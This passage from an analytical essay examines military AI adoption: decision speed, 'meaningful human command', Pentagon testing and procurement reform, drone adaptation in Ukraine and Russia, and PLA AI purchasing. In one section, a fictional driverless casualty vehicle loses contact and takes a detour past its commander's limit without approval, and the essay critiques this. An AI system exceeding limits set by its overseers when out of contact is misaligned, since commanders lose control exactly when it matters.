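Major Michael Brodka, a US Army intelligence officer, would go further and have the Army use lethal autonomous weapons with a human on the loop. He argued in *Military Review* in July 2026 that the Army's human-paced targeting leaves it with a "velocity gap" against the machine-speed warfare that China and Russia are pursuing, according to the Prosthetic Gods podcast episode *War at Machine-Speed*. The missile-defence precedent only partly supports him, because an attacking force, unlike a ship's crew facing an incoming missile, can often choose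 when to strike and may be aiming at people.

### Meaningful human command

One response to the limit on human decision speed is to have people decide before the machine's fast cycle starts. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that asking an overseer to approve or veto a particular strike comes far too late in the process. A commander might instead spend 30 minutes setting a mission in which a machine then makes 200 decisions. That averages nine seconds of human time per decision and does not delay the machine, but the commander does not see any of the decisions in advance.

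Hepworth and colleagues call such an arrangement "meaningful human command". Kate Devitt introduced the term in 2023 for directives that set out beforehand what an autonomous system may do. She modelled them on the advance instructions a patient gives doctors. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose, the desired result and the limits, and subordinates, some of them machines in this version, choose how to achieve that result.

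They offer it as a replacement for "meaningful human control", under which an operator watches a system and can intervene. They argue that constant supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and that it loses the speed that made the machine attractive. It also fits poorly with the chain of command, through which armed forces assign responsibility. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) defend meaningful human control against this drift towards "warfare at AI speed" and want its protections written into a treaty.

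Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional rescue. A soldier is badly wounded, enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, and the commander sends the casualty to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle proposes three routes. The commander picks the middle one, puts concealment ahead of speed, and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a 7 per cent detour. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without approval, and the commander approves the decision once contact returns.

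Hepworth and colleagues see this as disciplined initiative, the quality that armies want in a good subordinate. But it also means that the commander's limit stopped applying as soon as the radio failed, which is when a limit matters most. That is easy to accept when the machine is saving a life. If it were hunting a target and lost contact at the edge of its permitted area, the commander would probably want it to stop. Meaningful human command could allow for this, but someone would have to specify in advance which limits the machine may exceed.

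The concept also needs tools that do not exist yet. Commanders would have to express their intent in a form a machine can act on, and someone would have to check that the machine had interpreted it correctly. Researchers use questionnaires to measure how well people understand a machine, but Hepworth and colleagues say nobody has defined what it means for a machine to understand people. Human subordinates share a commander's training and culture, which fill many of the gaps in an order. Designers would have to build substitutes for these into the machine and test them before the mission.

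### When speed decides the contest

The formula measures only time, so an argument built on it assumes that the faster side wins. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, disputes this assumption for cyber defence in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). He writes that attackers have used self-spreading programs since 1988, and that preventive measures stop even the fastest of them without requiring AI. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, published the same month, similarly argues that deterrence still depends on people imagining what an opponent will do next.

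Defenders of delegation can reply that they mean only decisions with deadlines that people cannot meet, but the invented cycle shows how narrow that class may be. The cycle takes about 131 seconds with the officer and about 11 without, so removing the officer changes the outcome only when the deadline falls between those times. If the enemy's action leaves five minutes to respond, both versions are in time, and if it leaves five seconds, both are too late. A sea-skimming missile that arrives in 90 seconds falls within that range, but a planned strike on a bridge does not. The figure of 111 times therefore means little without knowing the deadline.

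Even when a decision is due too soon for people to make it, the machine still has to be right often enough. Saving two minutes by deciding in 11 seconds does not make up for shooting down an airliner, and two automatic systems that react to each other might start a fight neither government wanted. A writer in The Cipher Brief argues that full human control against a machine-speed adversary "guarantees we lose before we can control anything". That holds if every decision is due before people can make it, but most wars also involve slower decisions about where to fight, what to defend and when to stop.

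## The case for keeping slow checks

Decisions about where to fight and when to stop are slow by nature, and some writers think buying and testing weapons should stay partly slow too. They argue that checks turn a promising product into equipment soldiers can use. They also argue that armed forces lack good judgement more than they lack speed, so faster machines mostly bring people sooner to the point where they have to think.

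### Checks that make equipment usable

Jessica Tillipman, who studies government contracting at George Washington University's law school, criticises Hegseth's January memorandum in *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026). She argues that it treats any gain in governance as a loss of speed, and the reverse. By creating the Barrier Removal Board, she says, the memo turns a baseline into a negotiable exception. Hegseth's statement that month that "we are blowing up these barriers", reported by Lopez, gives her some support.

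When testing is the baseline, a project leader who wants to skip a test must persuade someone that it is unnecessary. Once waivers become routine, the tester must instead persuade a board created to remove barriers that the test matters for this particular project. The tester usually can't name the fault in advance, because the purpose of the test is to find it.

Tillipman also objects to the contract terms. The memo requires companies to permit "any lawful use" of their models, which leaves the government to manage the risks. It makes "model objectivity" a main purchasing standard without defining it or setting out how contracting officers should judge it. Retirements, buyouts and job cuts have left fewer staff to exercise this discretion. Tillipman sees a threat to honest procurement when officials can waive requirements but lack the capacity for oversight.

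Her zero-sum charge fits the January memo better than it fits NSPM-11, the order Trump signed in June. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains two separate assessments of that order. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the order requires both speed and safeguards. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but warns that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

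Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, are friendlier to the reformers. They think many of the barriers should have been removed long ago, but call removing them only half the work. The other half is building up staff, computing power, usable data, evaluation and security approval. A board can waive the rule that requires an evaluation, but that doesn't fix a shortage of people able to carry one out. They note that NSPM-11 calls for assurance without naming an office to provide it or funding it.

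Both offices that might do the job have lost staff. Kane and Chaudhry say that Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, puts the cut at nearly 74 per cent. The figures may differ because only one counts contractors. Either way, the office has far fewer people to examine models that change every few months.

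Kane and Chaudhry argue that skipping evaluation defeats the accelerators' own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has mapped how it fails. A 30-day deadline could then put software on the network that nobody relies on.

They assert this more than they demonstrate it, though Steckler has a case that fits. In 2024, during fighting with Houthi forces in Yemen, an American warship captain put off installing an AI-based update because of doubts about using it in combat. His other example fits less well. The Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, and some units left the Shadows at home when they deployed. But those crews knew exactly what was wrong with the Shadow, which was slow to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could handle. Soldiers drop equipment that doesn't suit them, even when its faults are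 well documented. The Army lacked a way to get the crews' knowledge to the people running the programme.

Failures that nobody has mapped can also lead people to trust a system too much. In 2003, American Patriot batteries over Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry blame a largely automatic mode of operation, which had led crews to accept whatever the system reported. Good evaluation would help with both too little trust and too much, since it shows users when to rely on a machine and when to doubt it. Excessive trust is harder to notice, because the Pentagon's usage figures would look excellent.

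### Delay also kills

Accelerators have a strong reply, and Steckler gives some of the evidence. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. He writes that hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of delays of several years.

Untested enemy weapons can still be dangerous. If an enemy fields 1,000 drones without proper trials and 600 fail, the other 400 still attack soldiers whose own, far more reliable drones are a year away from approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that if the Pentagon shrinks its workforce while treating AI as something that needs more research before wide use, it could end up with too few people to keep working the old way and no tools for a new one.

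The argument for skipping slow checks is most convincing when the current equipment is plainly getting people killed and the replacement is well understood. The mine-resistant vehicles met both conditions. Armies in southern Africa had already used V-shaped hulls against mines for decades. A newly released language model is well understood only if someone has tested it.

Haste can also commit an army to a wrong idea. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, suggests that slow adoption may be protecting the Pentagon from its enthusiasm. In the 1950s the US Army expected tactical nuclear weapons to define the next war, so it scrapped its regimental system and rebuilt each division around five "atomic-ready" battle groups. The Army abandoned the design within a few years.

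### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgement

The second argument would hold even if every new system worked perfectly. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which correspond to the four steps of the OODA loop. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. Machine learning has made prediction easier, and when something becomes easier to get, people want more of whatever is used with it, just as a fall in the price of bread increases sales of butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect human judgement to become more valuable, and they develop this argument at length in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022).

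A small calculation shows how the two differ. Software estimates the probability *p* that an approaching aircraft is hostile. Holding fire against a real attacker would cost *L*, and shooting down an innocent aircraft would cost *C*. The expected loss is *p* × *L* from holding fire and (1 − *p*) × *C* from shooting, so the crew should shoot only if

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *C* is nine times *L*, the crew needs to be more than 90 per cent sure. If the two are equal, 50 per cent is enough. Better software improves the estimate of *p*, but it can't determine *C* and *L*, which depend on whether the country is at war, who might be on board and what the government is trying to achieve.

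Sometimes one set of values fits every case. A commander can then fix them in advance and let a machine apply them thousands of times, as navies do against incoming missiles. When the values change with the situation, every prediction needs a fresh judgement, and more predictions mean more work for people. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect much of that work to fall on junior soldiers, who would need to understand local politics as well as the software. They sort military tasks by how much good data exists and how hard the judgement is:

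| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

War tends to move tasks towards the bottom right, partly because the enemy adapts. An opponent facing a machine that predicts well will try to change the problem by inventing new tactics, feeding the machine false data or presenting targets that are morally harder to strike. Goldfarb and Lindsay think this could make wars that use a lot of AI longer and less decisive, which is nearly the opposite of what the word "hyperwar" suggests.

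Their work predates models that can draft a campaign plan and the arguments for it. Someone must still decide what the campaign is for. But such a model could learn from past decisions how commanders tend to weigh outcomes, and a commander might then approve the pattern once instead of judging each case. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had already qualified their economic theory. They write that prediction and judgement are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult", and that in complex settings the effect depends heavily on whether better prediction makes automated decisions possible. Human judgement may therefore become more valuable in some military tasks and less valuable in others.

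Accelerators can also argue that AI leaves more time for judgment, because an officer whose software sorts a day's drone video in minutes has longer to think about the strike. That is a real benefit, provided the officer is allowed to spend the saved time thinking. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that about two weeks into any conflict a force has worked through its prepared target list, and that commanders then start asking how fast it can produce more. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, sees a similar problem in headquarters, where he thinks the scarcest resource is now the willingness to say no. AI quickly produces plausible plans, and a plan that looks complete can hide the fact that nobody chose between priorities.

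The case for keeping slow checks applies to those in which somebody weighs outcomes, such as writing rules of engagement or approving a strike near a hospital. It doesn't apply to a security form that sits in a queue for three months, because nobody is exercising judgement while it waits.

### Imagining the other side

In a crisis, the most important judgement may be about what an opponent will do. Ved Shinde's essay for the Lowy Institute argues that people, unlike machines, can see a situation from an opponent's side and de-escalate. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, several of President Kennedy's advisers favoured air strikes at first, and the group needed days of argument to settle on a naval blockade.

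Shinde discusses a thought experiment by Horowitz in which the American ships in that blockade are autonomous and will fire on any Soviet vessel that crosses the line. In theory this might deter better than a human crew. The Soviets would know that nobody on the American side could lose their nerve, so the choice to start a war would rest with them. But Washington would first have to convince Moscow that the ships really were autonomous, and Moscow might think the warning was a bluff. A technical fault could also start a fight that neither government wanted.

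The accelerators answer that a missile arrives whether or not the defender understands the person who sent it, and that an opponent who expects a slow response has less reason to hold back. Both points are fair, but they concern decisions made in seconds during an engagement, while Kennedy's advisers were debating whether to fight at all. Shinde's argument applies to decisions that could start or widen a war. He does not object to fast tools, and says that the Pentagon's Maven targeting software speeds up decisions without sacrificing analytical judgement.

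### Deliberation as part of legitimate government

A government uses force in its citizens' name and often at their risk. Legislatures debate budgets and demand reports partly so that people outside the chain of command can object before the money is spent or the weapon is in use. On this view, the public loses its chance to object when a decision is made fast, and that is a loss even if the decision turns out well.

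Enow, in *The 30-Day problem*, a student essay for Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, asks whether democracies can afford this. She describes a "democracy speed gap". An authoritarian government, in her illustration, could choose an AI model on Monday and have it running nationwide by Friday, while a democracy works through privacy law, procurement rules and legislative oversight. She replies that scrutiny finds mistakes. China's Covid-tracking apps wrongly flagged people as infection risks, she writes, and confined millions who had no effective way to challenge the result. The European Union's long debate over its AI Act, by contrast, dealt with bias, transparency and accountability. (The Act exempts systems used solely for military purposes, so it is weak evidence about defence.)

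Enow does not defend every delay, and she calls the choice between speed and democracy a false one. She would have legislators set broad limits and let standing expert bodies make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit. Regulators would specify the required performance and let developers work out how to achieve it.

Supporters of acceleration could add that voters elected the president whose appointees want to go faster, and that most Pentagon paperwork has little to do with public debate. The democratic argument is therefore strongest for checks that Congress wrote into law, which the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive anyway. It is weaker for internal rules, unless they produce information that Congress needs. Nguyen wants Congress to write the new assurance and accountability measures into law, so that they no longer depend on one administration's goodwill.

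### Steckler's middle position

Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, takes a middle position. He describes eight kinds of barrier to military AI, from technical limits to human approval, and asks whether each one serves a purpose.

He would end the habits that protect failing programmes and shut out new suppliers. He wants the Pentagon to favour contracts that reward performance, buy from small specialised firms, including foreign ones, and quickly drop products that don't work. One of his models is SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees that won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

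Testing, evaluation and oversight he would modernise and keep. He wants:

- specialists who attack new systems as an enemy would, by corrupting their training data or fooling their sensors
- more simulators, and ranges where units can crash drones while they learn
- minimum standards for how mature a technology must be and which other systems it must work with, now that the Pentagon has abolished its old requirements process
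- anonymous channels through which troops can report equipment that fails

The amount of testing would depend on the system. Ukraine has cut its approval time for drones and other unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his unit doesn't worry about bad products: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This works because the drones are cheap and a person still flies them. Steckler wants much closer scrutiny of platforms that carry out complex operations, but he sets no threshold for the many systems in between.

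His historical cases give evidence both for and against slow checks. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War before testing was complete, and engine trouble destroyed more of the aircraft than the enemy did. But the B-29 entered combat only 14 months before Japan surrendered, so another year of testing would have left it about two months of combat.

Steckler would allow AI full autonomy in some defensive tasks, such as intercepting a missile headed for a city, but wants people to weigh the risk to civilians in a strike. He admits that attack and defence can be hard to separate, since a Ukrainian unit that attacks to push back an invader is arguably doing both. He most wants to preserve a clear and enforceable rule about who answers for the result.

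### What would show that a check is worth its delay

Both camps argue mostly from memorable cases. The B-29 shows that more testing can save lives, and the mine-resistant vehicles show that waiting can lead to deaths, but neither case shows how often this happens. To judge a particular check, officials would need to know how many serious faults it finds that nothing else would have caught, and what troops go without while they wait.

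Suppose 100 software updates each go through a ten-day evaluation, and four such faults are found. The delays total 1,000 days, or 250 days for each fault. That is easy to justify if each fault would have sent a missile into the wrong building, but hard to justify if the faults were minor and the updates would have stopped the enemy from jamming drones.

The Barrier Removal Board could collect much of the evidence itself by recording every waiver and comparing later failure rates in systems that skipped a test and systems that were tested. Teams will tend to request waivers for products they already think are safe, which would make skipping tests look safer than it is. For low-risk office software, the board could avoid this problem by granting some waivers at random. It could also test Kane and Chaudhry's claim about operators by combining the waiver records with the data the Pentagon already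 plans to collect on how much people use each system. If they are right, troops should be more likely to still be using a system months later if it was evaluated.

Officials should also distinguish working time from waiting time. If a security approval takes 210 days and the assessor works on it for only ten, hiring more assessors could remove most of the delay without removing the check. Kane and Chaudhry similarly propose making quick, provisional security approval the normal route for AI models that change often, while keeping a separate, independent test of whether the model does what its maker claims.

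The independent test can be simple for software that recognises objects. In 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified 60 per cent of objects correctly and human analysts identified 84 per cent. Those figures are too old to describe the current system, but repeating the comparison with each new version would show a commander how closely to check its output. Planning software is harder to judge because there is no correct campaign plan to compare its output with. The US Army War College article *From Reliability to Fit* points out that it is easy to measure whether something is faster, but not whether it is better. The Pentagon could have some staffs plan an exercise with the software and others without it, then ask experienced officers to compare the plans without knowing which ones were made with the software.

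## Do rivals adapt faster?

Whether a test is worth its delay depends partly on what an enemy can do in the meantime. Much of the case for hurrying relies on the claim, which Ruzic makes at length, that Russia and China adapt faster than Western governments. The long war between Russia and Ukraine has left a record of what each side changed and roughly when. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so claims about its speed depend mostly on what its officers write and what its military asks to buy.

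### Russia and the Lancet

Ruzic's main Russian example is the Lancet, a loitering munition that ZALA makes for $30,000 to $35,000 each. Russia uses it mostly against artillery. A reconnaissance drone finds the target, sends its position and often films the strike.

Army Recognition's *Russia Launches Over 2800 Lancet Drones Targeting Ukrainian Artillery* cites a Russian media report from January 2025 that counted 2,806 launches. According to that report, 2,182 of them, or 77.7 per cent, hit their targets, destroying 738 and damaging 1,444. Another 417 had no confirmed result, so the other 207 presumably missed. Ruzic dates the total of roughly 2,800 to mid-2024, but ZALA's *2,000 Lancets have been used by the Russian Army* gives a count of 2,000 on 30 June 2024, so his date seems to be about six months too early.

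The figures give a rough estimate of Ruzic's measure, cost per effect. At $30,000 each, 2,806 Lancets cost about $84 million, or $39,000 for each claimed hit and $114,000 for each target destroyed. Even the higher figure is far less than the value of a self-propelled gun, which is several million dollars.

But the hit rate is a Russian claim about a selected group of launches. ZALA says the total covers only "openly published episodes", as counted by the website LostArmour. Shephard Media's *Russia reaches new monthly record for Lancet use in Ukraine* describes LostArmour as pro-Russian. A crew has more reason to publish a hit than a miss. If another 1,000 Lancets had missed and never appeared online, the true rate would be 57 per cent.

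A hit may also do little harm. Oryx (2022), a site that tracks equipment losses from photographs and video, noted that the Lancet's light warhead does not always destroy what it strikes, and that some of the published clips show attacks on obvious decoys. Forbes' *Spiking The Guns* (2024) quotes a report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, about a Ukrainian officer who had seen his gun "destroyed" several times online, though it was fine.

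The figures do not show the Lancet pulling ahead of Ukrainian defences either. In January 2024, after 1,000 published uses, ZALA reported that 84 per cent had damaged or destroyed their targets. The overall rate later fell to 77.7 per cent, which implies a rate of only about 74 per cent for the next 1,806 uses. Ukrainian decoys and jamming may have improved faster than the Lancet did, or LostArmour may have started to find more of the failures. Published uses also fell after peaking at 303 in May 2024. DefenseMirror's *Lancet Loitering Munitions Linked to More Than 4,000 Uses in Ukraine Conflict* (2025) implies an average of about 120 a month between July 2024 and November 2025.

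Ruzic focuses more on how upgrades reach the troops. Operators tell ZALA what the drone lacks, its engineers respond within weeks, and the next production run includes the change, without formal certification in between. ZALA lists a thermal camera for night attacks, better guidance, longer range and protection against jamming. Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Lancets found a redesigned antenna and an apparently stronger warhead on the 2025 model, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. Outsiders have therefore observed some of the upgrades, but nobody has published the dates of a complaint and its fix, which would confirm that the process takes weeks. Even when the first upgraded drones arrive quickly, wide use can take much longer. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, reported that developers had given the Lancet machine learning and more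 range but had yet to scale up its use.

An example with clearer dates involves engines rather than AI. Russia began to send more jet-powered attack drones in late April 2026, and by August they were a regular part of its daily strikes, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026). A Ukrainian air force spokesman said that Ukraine was shooting down about 60 per cent of them, compared with 90 to 95 per cent of slower piston-engined drones. Russia took about four months to make this change on a large scale, which fits Ruzic's picture of an enemy that adapts within a year.

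Ukraine has been adapting too. Sources cited in April by Euromaidan Press (2026), a Ukrainian outlet, thought that Russia's top-down bureaucracy was holding back its innovation, although they still considered Rubicon, its centre for new drone tactics, a deadly threat. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said that his drone units had hit 50 per cent more verified targets in March than in February. These claims come from the Ukrainian side, just as the Lancet figures come from the Russian side. But Russian commentators have also acknowledged Ukraine's advantage in drones, according to Shevchuk's *Ukrainian drones have changed the course of the war*, which summarises the Institute for the Study of War.

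### Why Ukraine can adapt in weeks

An adaptation cycle includes several waits: for somebody to notice the problem, find the money, design a fix, get it approved and send it to the troops. Ukraine has shortened most of these waits, and Ruzic calls it the world's most rapidly adapting military AI system.

Donations shorten Ukraine's wait for military funding. United24, a government fundraising platform, and Come Back Alive, a charity, raise money for a specific need and can meet it within days, compared with the Pentagon's two-year wait for budget funding. Brave1, a government defence technology programme, reduces the time needed to find and approve products. It takes drones, image-recognition software and jamming equipment from companies and gets them into combat within weeks.

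Engineers who work close to the units can design solutions to problems faster. An engineer who has watched a drone lose its video link doesn't need a written requirement, and can load new software onto the next drone and see whether it works. The drone makers, many of them small firms or volunteers, deal directly with the pilots.

Ukraine also logs and verifies every drone strike and awards the unit points, which feed a bonus system for operators, according to DroneXL (2026). The government can therefore learn what works far more reliably than it could from online videos. But points give units a reason to exaggerate, so the reliability of the data depends on the verification. Crews may also choose targets for their points rather than their military importance.

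Private money has also paid for AI. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, funded the Bumblebee, a drone whose software can steer the last part of an attack by itself. Ukrainian troops were using it by early 2025, and it had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by that spring. Russian intelligence was already studying the drone. Ruzic reports that officers who examined captured ones praised the quality of the components.

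Even Ukraine's speed does not give it a lasting lead. Improved defences can make the best drone useless within a few weeks, according to an analyst cited by Army Technology. Jammers cannot affect drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, but these drones reportedly still fail to hit a target up to 80 per cent of the time.

Because Ukraine's survival is threatened, its regulators tolerate untested equipment, its public keeps donating, and its soldiers and engineers accept the personal risk. Ruzic thinks no peacetime government can reproduce that threat. A peacetime army also has no enemy whose jamming would reveal faults in its equipment. Steckler similarly doubts that the Pentagon's barriers will fall quickly without "an existential motivator", and he expects some to remain even in a total war, because money and urgency cannot immediately create factories or substitutes for Chinese drone parts.

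Ukraine's elected government, which receives Western help, adapts at least as fast as Russia's authoritarian one. This weakens a common explanation for the gap, that democratic oversight slows adaptation. Being at war seems to matter more than being free of such oversight. If so, comparing wartime Russia with the peacetime United States gives little indication of how the two would compare if both were fighting.

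### Dissipative warfare

Ruzic argues that China, which is at peace, has adopted Russia's habits by choice rather than under the pressure of war. He cites standing channels that bring commercial AI into the military, technical standards set by the state, and an industrial policy that does not wait for a crisis. He acknowledges that he inferred this model from outward signs because the institutions are closed to foreigners.

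He also thinks that Chinese theorists have noticed how slowly Western governments decide. His evidence is "dissipative warfare", an idea from the military writer Wang Ronghui. Wang set it out in two articles in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), in May 2023 and September 2025. The Jamestown Foundation's *Dissipative Warfare* summarises both. In a war of attrition, the side with more people, minerals and factories can outlast the other. Wang argues that AI has made some of those advantages less important, and that victory will go to the side that keeps its own system in order while creating disorder in the enemy's.

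He borrows the term "entropy" from physics, where it is a measure of disorder. He argues that a force should raise the enemy's entropy until the enemy can no longer operate as a whole, using a rapid loop of sensing, deciding, acting and evaluating, much like Boyd's. The force should target the connections between units and headquarters more than soldiers and tanks. He assumes that nuclear weapons deter both sides from all-out war, so his approach relies less on bloodshed and more on political isolation, economic blockade and diplomatic pressure. A government can also use it in peacetime.

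Ruzic reads this as a plan to exploit human approval, certification and audits. If each American response has to pass through several reviews, an attacker could create new problems faster than the reviewers could deal with the old ones. That would be a sensible use of the theory, but the Jamestown summary doesn't mention Western approval procedures, and the link appears to be Ruzic's inference. Any opponent that decides slowly would be vulnerable, including one whose generals have to wait for a political leader's permission.

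It is also unclear how far the idea has spread. Wang Ronghui's current post is unknown. According to the Jamestown analysis, the PLA will probably adopt the idea to some degree, since the newspaper published him twice and his argument fits official strategy. But the analysis found no further discussion in open sources and judged it too early to assess any effect on real plans. The two articles are evidence of what a Chinese officer is allowed to argue in public, not of how fast the PLA acts.

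### What the PLA buys

Procurement records come closer to showing what rivals do. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 public AI-related requests that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. Many gave suppliers only three to six months to finish. The requests cover software that recommends targets, systems to control more than 80 aircraft at once, and tools for predicting unrest from news and social media.

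That is fast, but none of the requests was for a major weapon. Most had small budgets, and Probasco and colleagues think many were trials from which the PLA expected little. It is therefore fairer to compare them with an American prototype than with a twelve-year weapons programme. Hegseth's seven pace-setting projects also had six months to produce a demonstration. The records cannot show whether a product worked or whether any unit adopted it. Many of the requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes the kind of young firm Ukraine relies on. The PLA does not always apply this rule, since it has asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

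The evidence from contract awards is similarly mixed. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 awards from the same two years. Of the 15 most successful suppliers, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. But among the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, almost three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. The 2,090 awards with a published value came to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The real total must be higher, because secret contracts are missing. The PLA is clearly buying from new companies, but the public evidence suggests that these purchases are small.

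### Commanders, purges and trust in machines

Chinese military writers describe obstacles that Pentagon reformers would recognise. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers linked to the PLA. The writers want AI to speed up the kill chain but complain of scarce data, weak algorithms and commanders who do not understand AI. The RAND team warns that journals may not reflect what units do.

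CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which examined an earlier set of articles, found that many Chinese experts worried that unreliable AI could kill civilians, hit friendly troops or start a war. The RAND study, which covers 2024 and the first half of 2025, found little attention to escalation. Opinion may have shifted, or the two studies may have covered different kinds of authors.

The PLA's official position is that human commanders have the final say over AI. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles for phrases expressing this position. He found them in 45 articles from 2018 and 153 from 2025, a 240 per cent increase, while the newspaper's coverage of AI grew by 160 per cent. He treats the phrases as an institutional commitment, not as proof of what officers believe or do. If the PLA keeps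 that commitment, Chinese decisions also wait for human approval, and both sides would face the delay that Ruzic sees as a Western weakness.

China is meanwhile short of senior commanders to give approval. In January 2026 its defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, two of the most experienced generals on the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Lim writes that five of the six members Xi Jinping appointed to it in 2022 are now gone. Xi remains, along with Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. The Communist Party expelled the two generals in September, and The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported that important posts were still empty. *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright, 2026) reported that the purge was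 still going on in November.

The purges are well documented, but their effect on the PLA's adoption of AI is a guess. Officers who fear investigation may avoid risky decisions, including the decision to trust new software, and vacancies in senior posts can delay anything that needs senior approval. But the purges could also speed up adoption. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision-support systems partly because it doubts its officers' judgement, and Lim sees the purges and the enthusiasm for AI as two results of the same distrust. A leader who trusts neither his generals nor their subordinates might adopt such systems quickly and still insist on approving every important action himself.

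### When slow adoption cancels a technical lead

American companies release the strongest models first, so the United States can afford to adopt them somewhat more slowly than China does and still have the better model in use. How much more slowly follows from a simple formula:

fielded lead = lead in model release + rival's deployment delay − own deployment delay

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures closed models' lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The lead is the time since a public closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

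Suppose the PLA needs 90 days to put a new model into use and an American agency needs 210, the federal average for security approval. The fielded lead is 93 + 90 − 210 = −27 days. The agency's model is the equivalent of 27 days older than the PLA's, even though the American company was first by three months. Other delays, again with a lead of 93 days, give these results:

| American delay | Chinese delay: 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
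|---|---|---|---|
| **30 days** | 93 days ahead | 153 ahead | 243 ahead |
| **210 days** | 87 behind | 27 behind | 63 ahead |
| **365 days** | 242 behind | 182 behind | 92 behind |

The American lead disappears once the American adoption delay is more than 93 days longer than the Chinese one. Meeting Hegseth's 30-day target would preserve the lead in every column, and so would a delay of 120 days. That leaves time for a fairly thorough check, provided it isn't held up in a queue.

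The answer depends on which estimate of the lead is used. When Kimi's weights came out in November, the gap was 64 days, which would put the agency in the example 56 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, which would leave the two sides almost level. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private, and so harder to train for. With a lead of that size, the agency would still be four to six months ahead after a 120-day delay.

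The Chinese delay is the least certain number. The 90-day and 180-day columns come from deadlines in the PLA's requests, which run from contract signing to project completion. They leave out the tender beforehand and any wider use afterwards, so the true delay could be much longer. If the PLA also took 210 days, the United States would keep its full 93-day lead. The claim that slow American adoption has wasted a technical advantage therefore requires evidence of fast Chinese adoption, which public records do not contain.

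The choice of supplier can delay an agency as much as the approval process. An agency might insist on running an American open-weight model on its own computers so that no company could switch it off. Raschka puts the best of those models, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the leading closed models and 84 days behind Kimi. The agency would already be behind before testing began.

A lead measured in days is also not yet a military advantage. Andrew Lohn writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 CSET report, that winning the AI race guarantees no military benefit without a theory of how better AI leads to victory. The Lancet's makers have relied on small smuggled Nvidia computers to guide it, and a newer language model in Moscow would not help it find a howitzer. A staff that uses AI to summarise reports might not notice that its model was 27 days older than the enemy's,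 but the difference might matter to a team searching its own networks for flaws if the newer model could find one that the older model had missed.

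## Can defence buying be made faster without losing what its checks catch?

An American agency that needs a year to approve new software loses its head start over China unless China is nearly as slow. Since early 2025 the Pentagon has tried to shorten these delays by changing how it sets requirements, signs contracts, approves software and assigns responsibility. Most of these changes are too new to have measurable results, but a drone programme that tried to move quickly under the old rules and eight years' experience with a faster buying route give some idea of what to expect.

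### Requirements without the joint review

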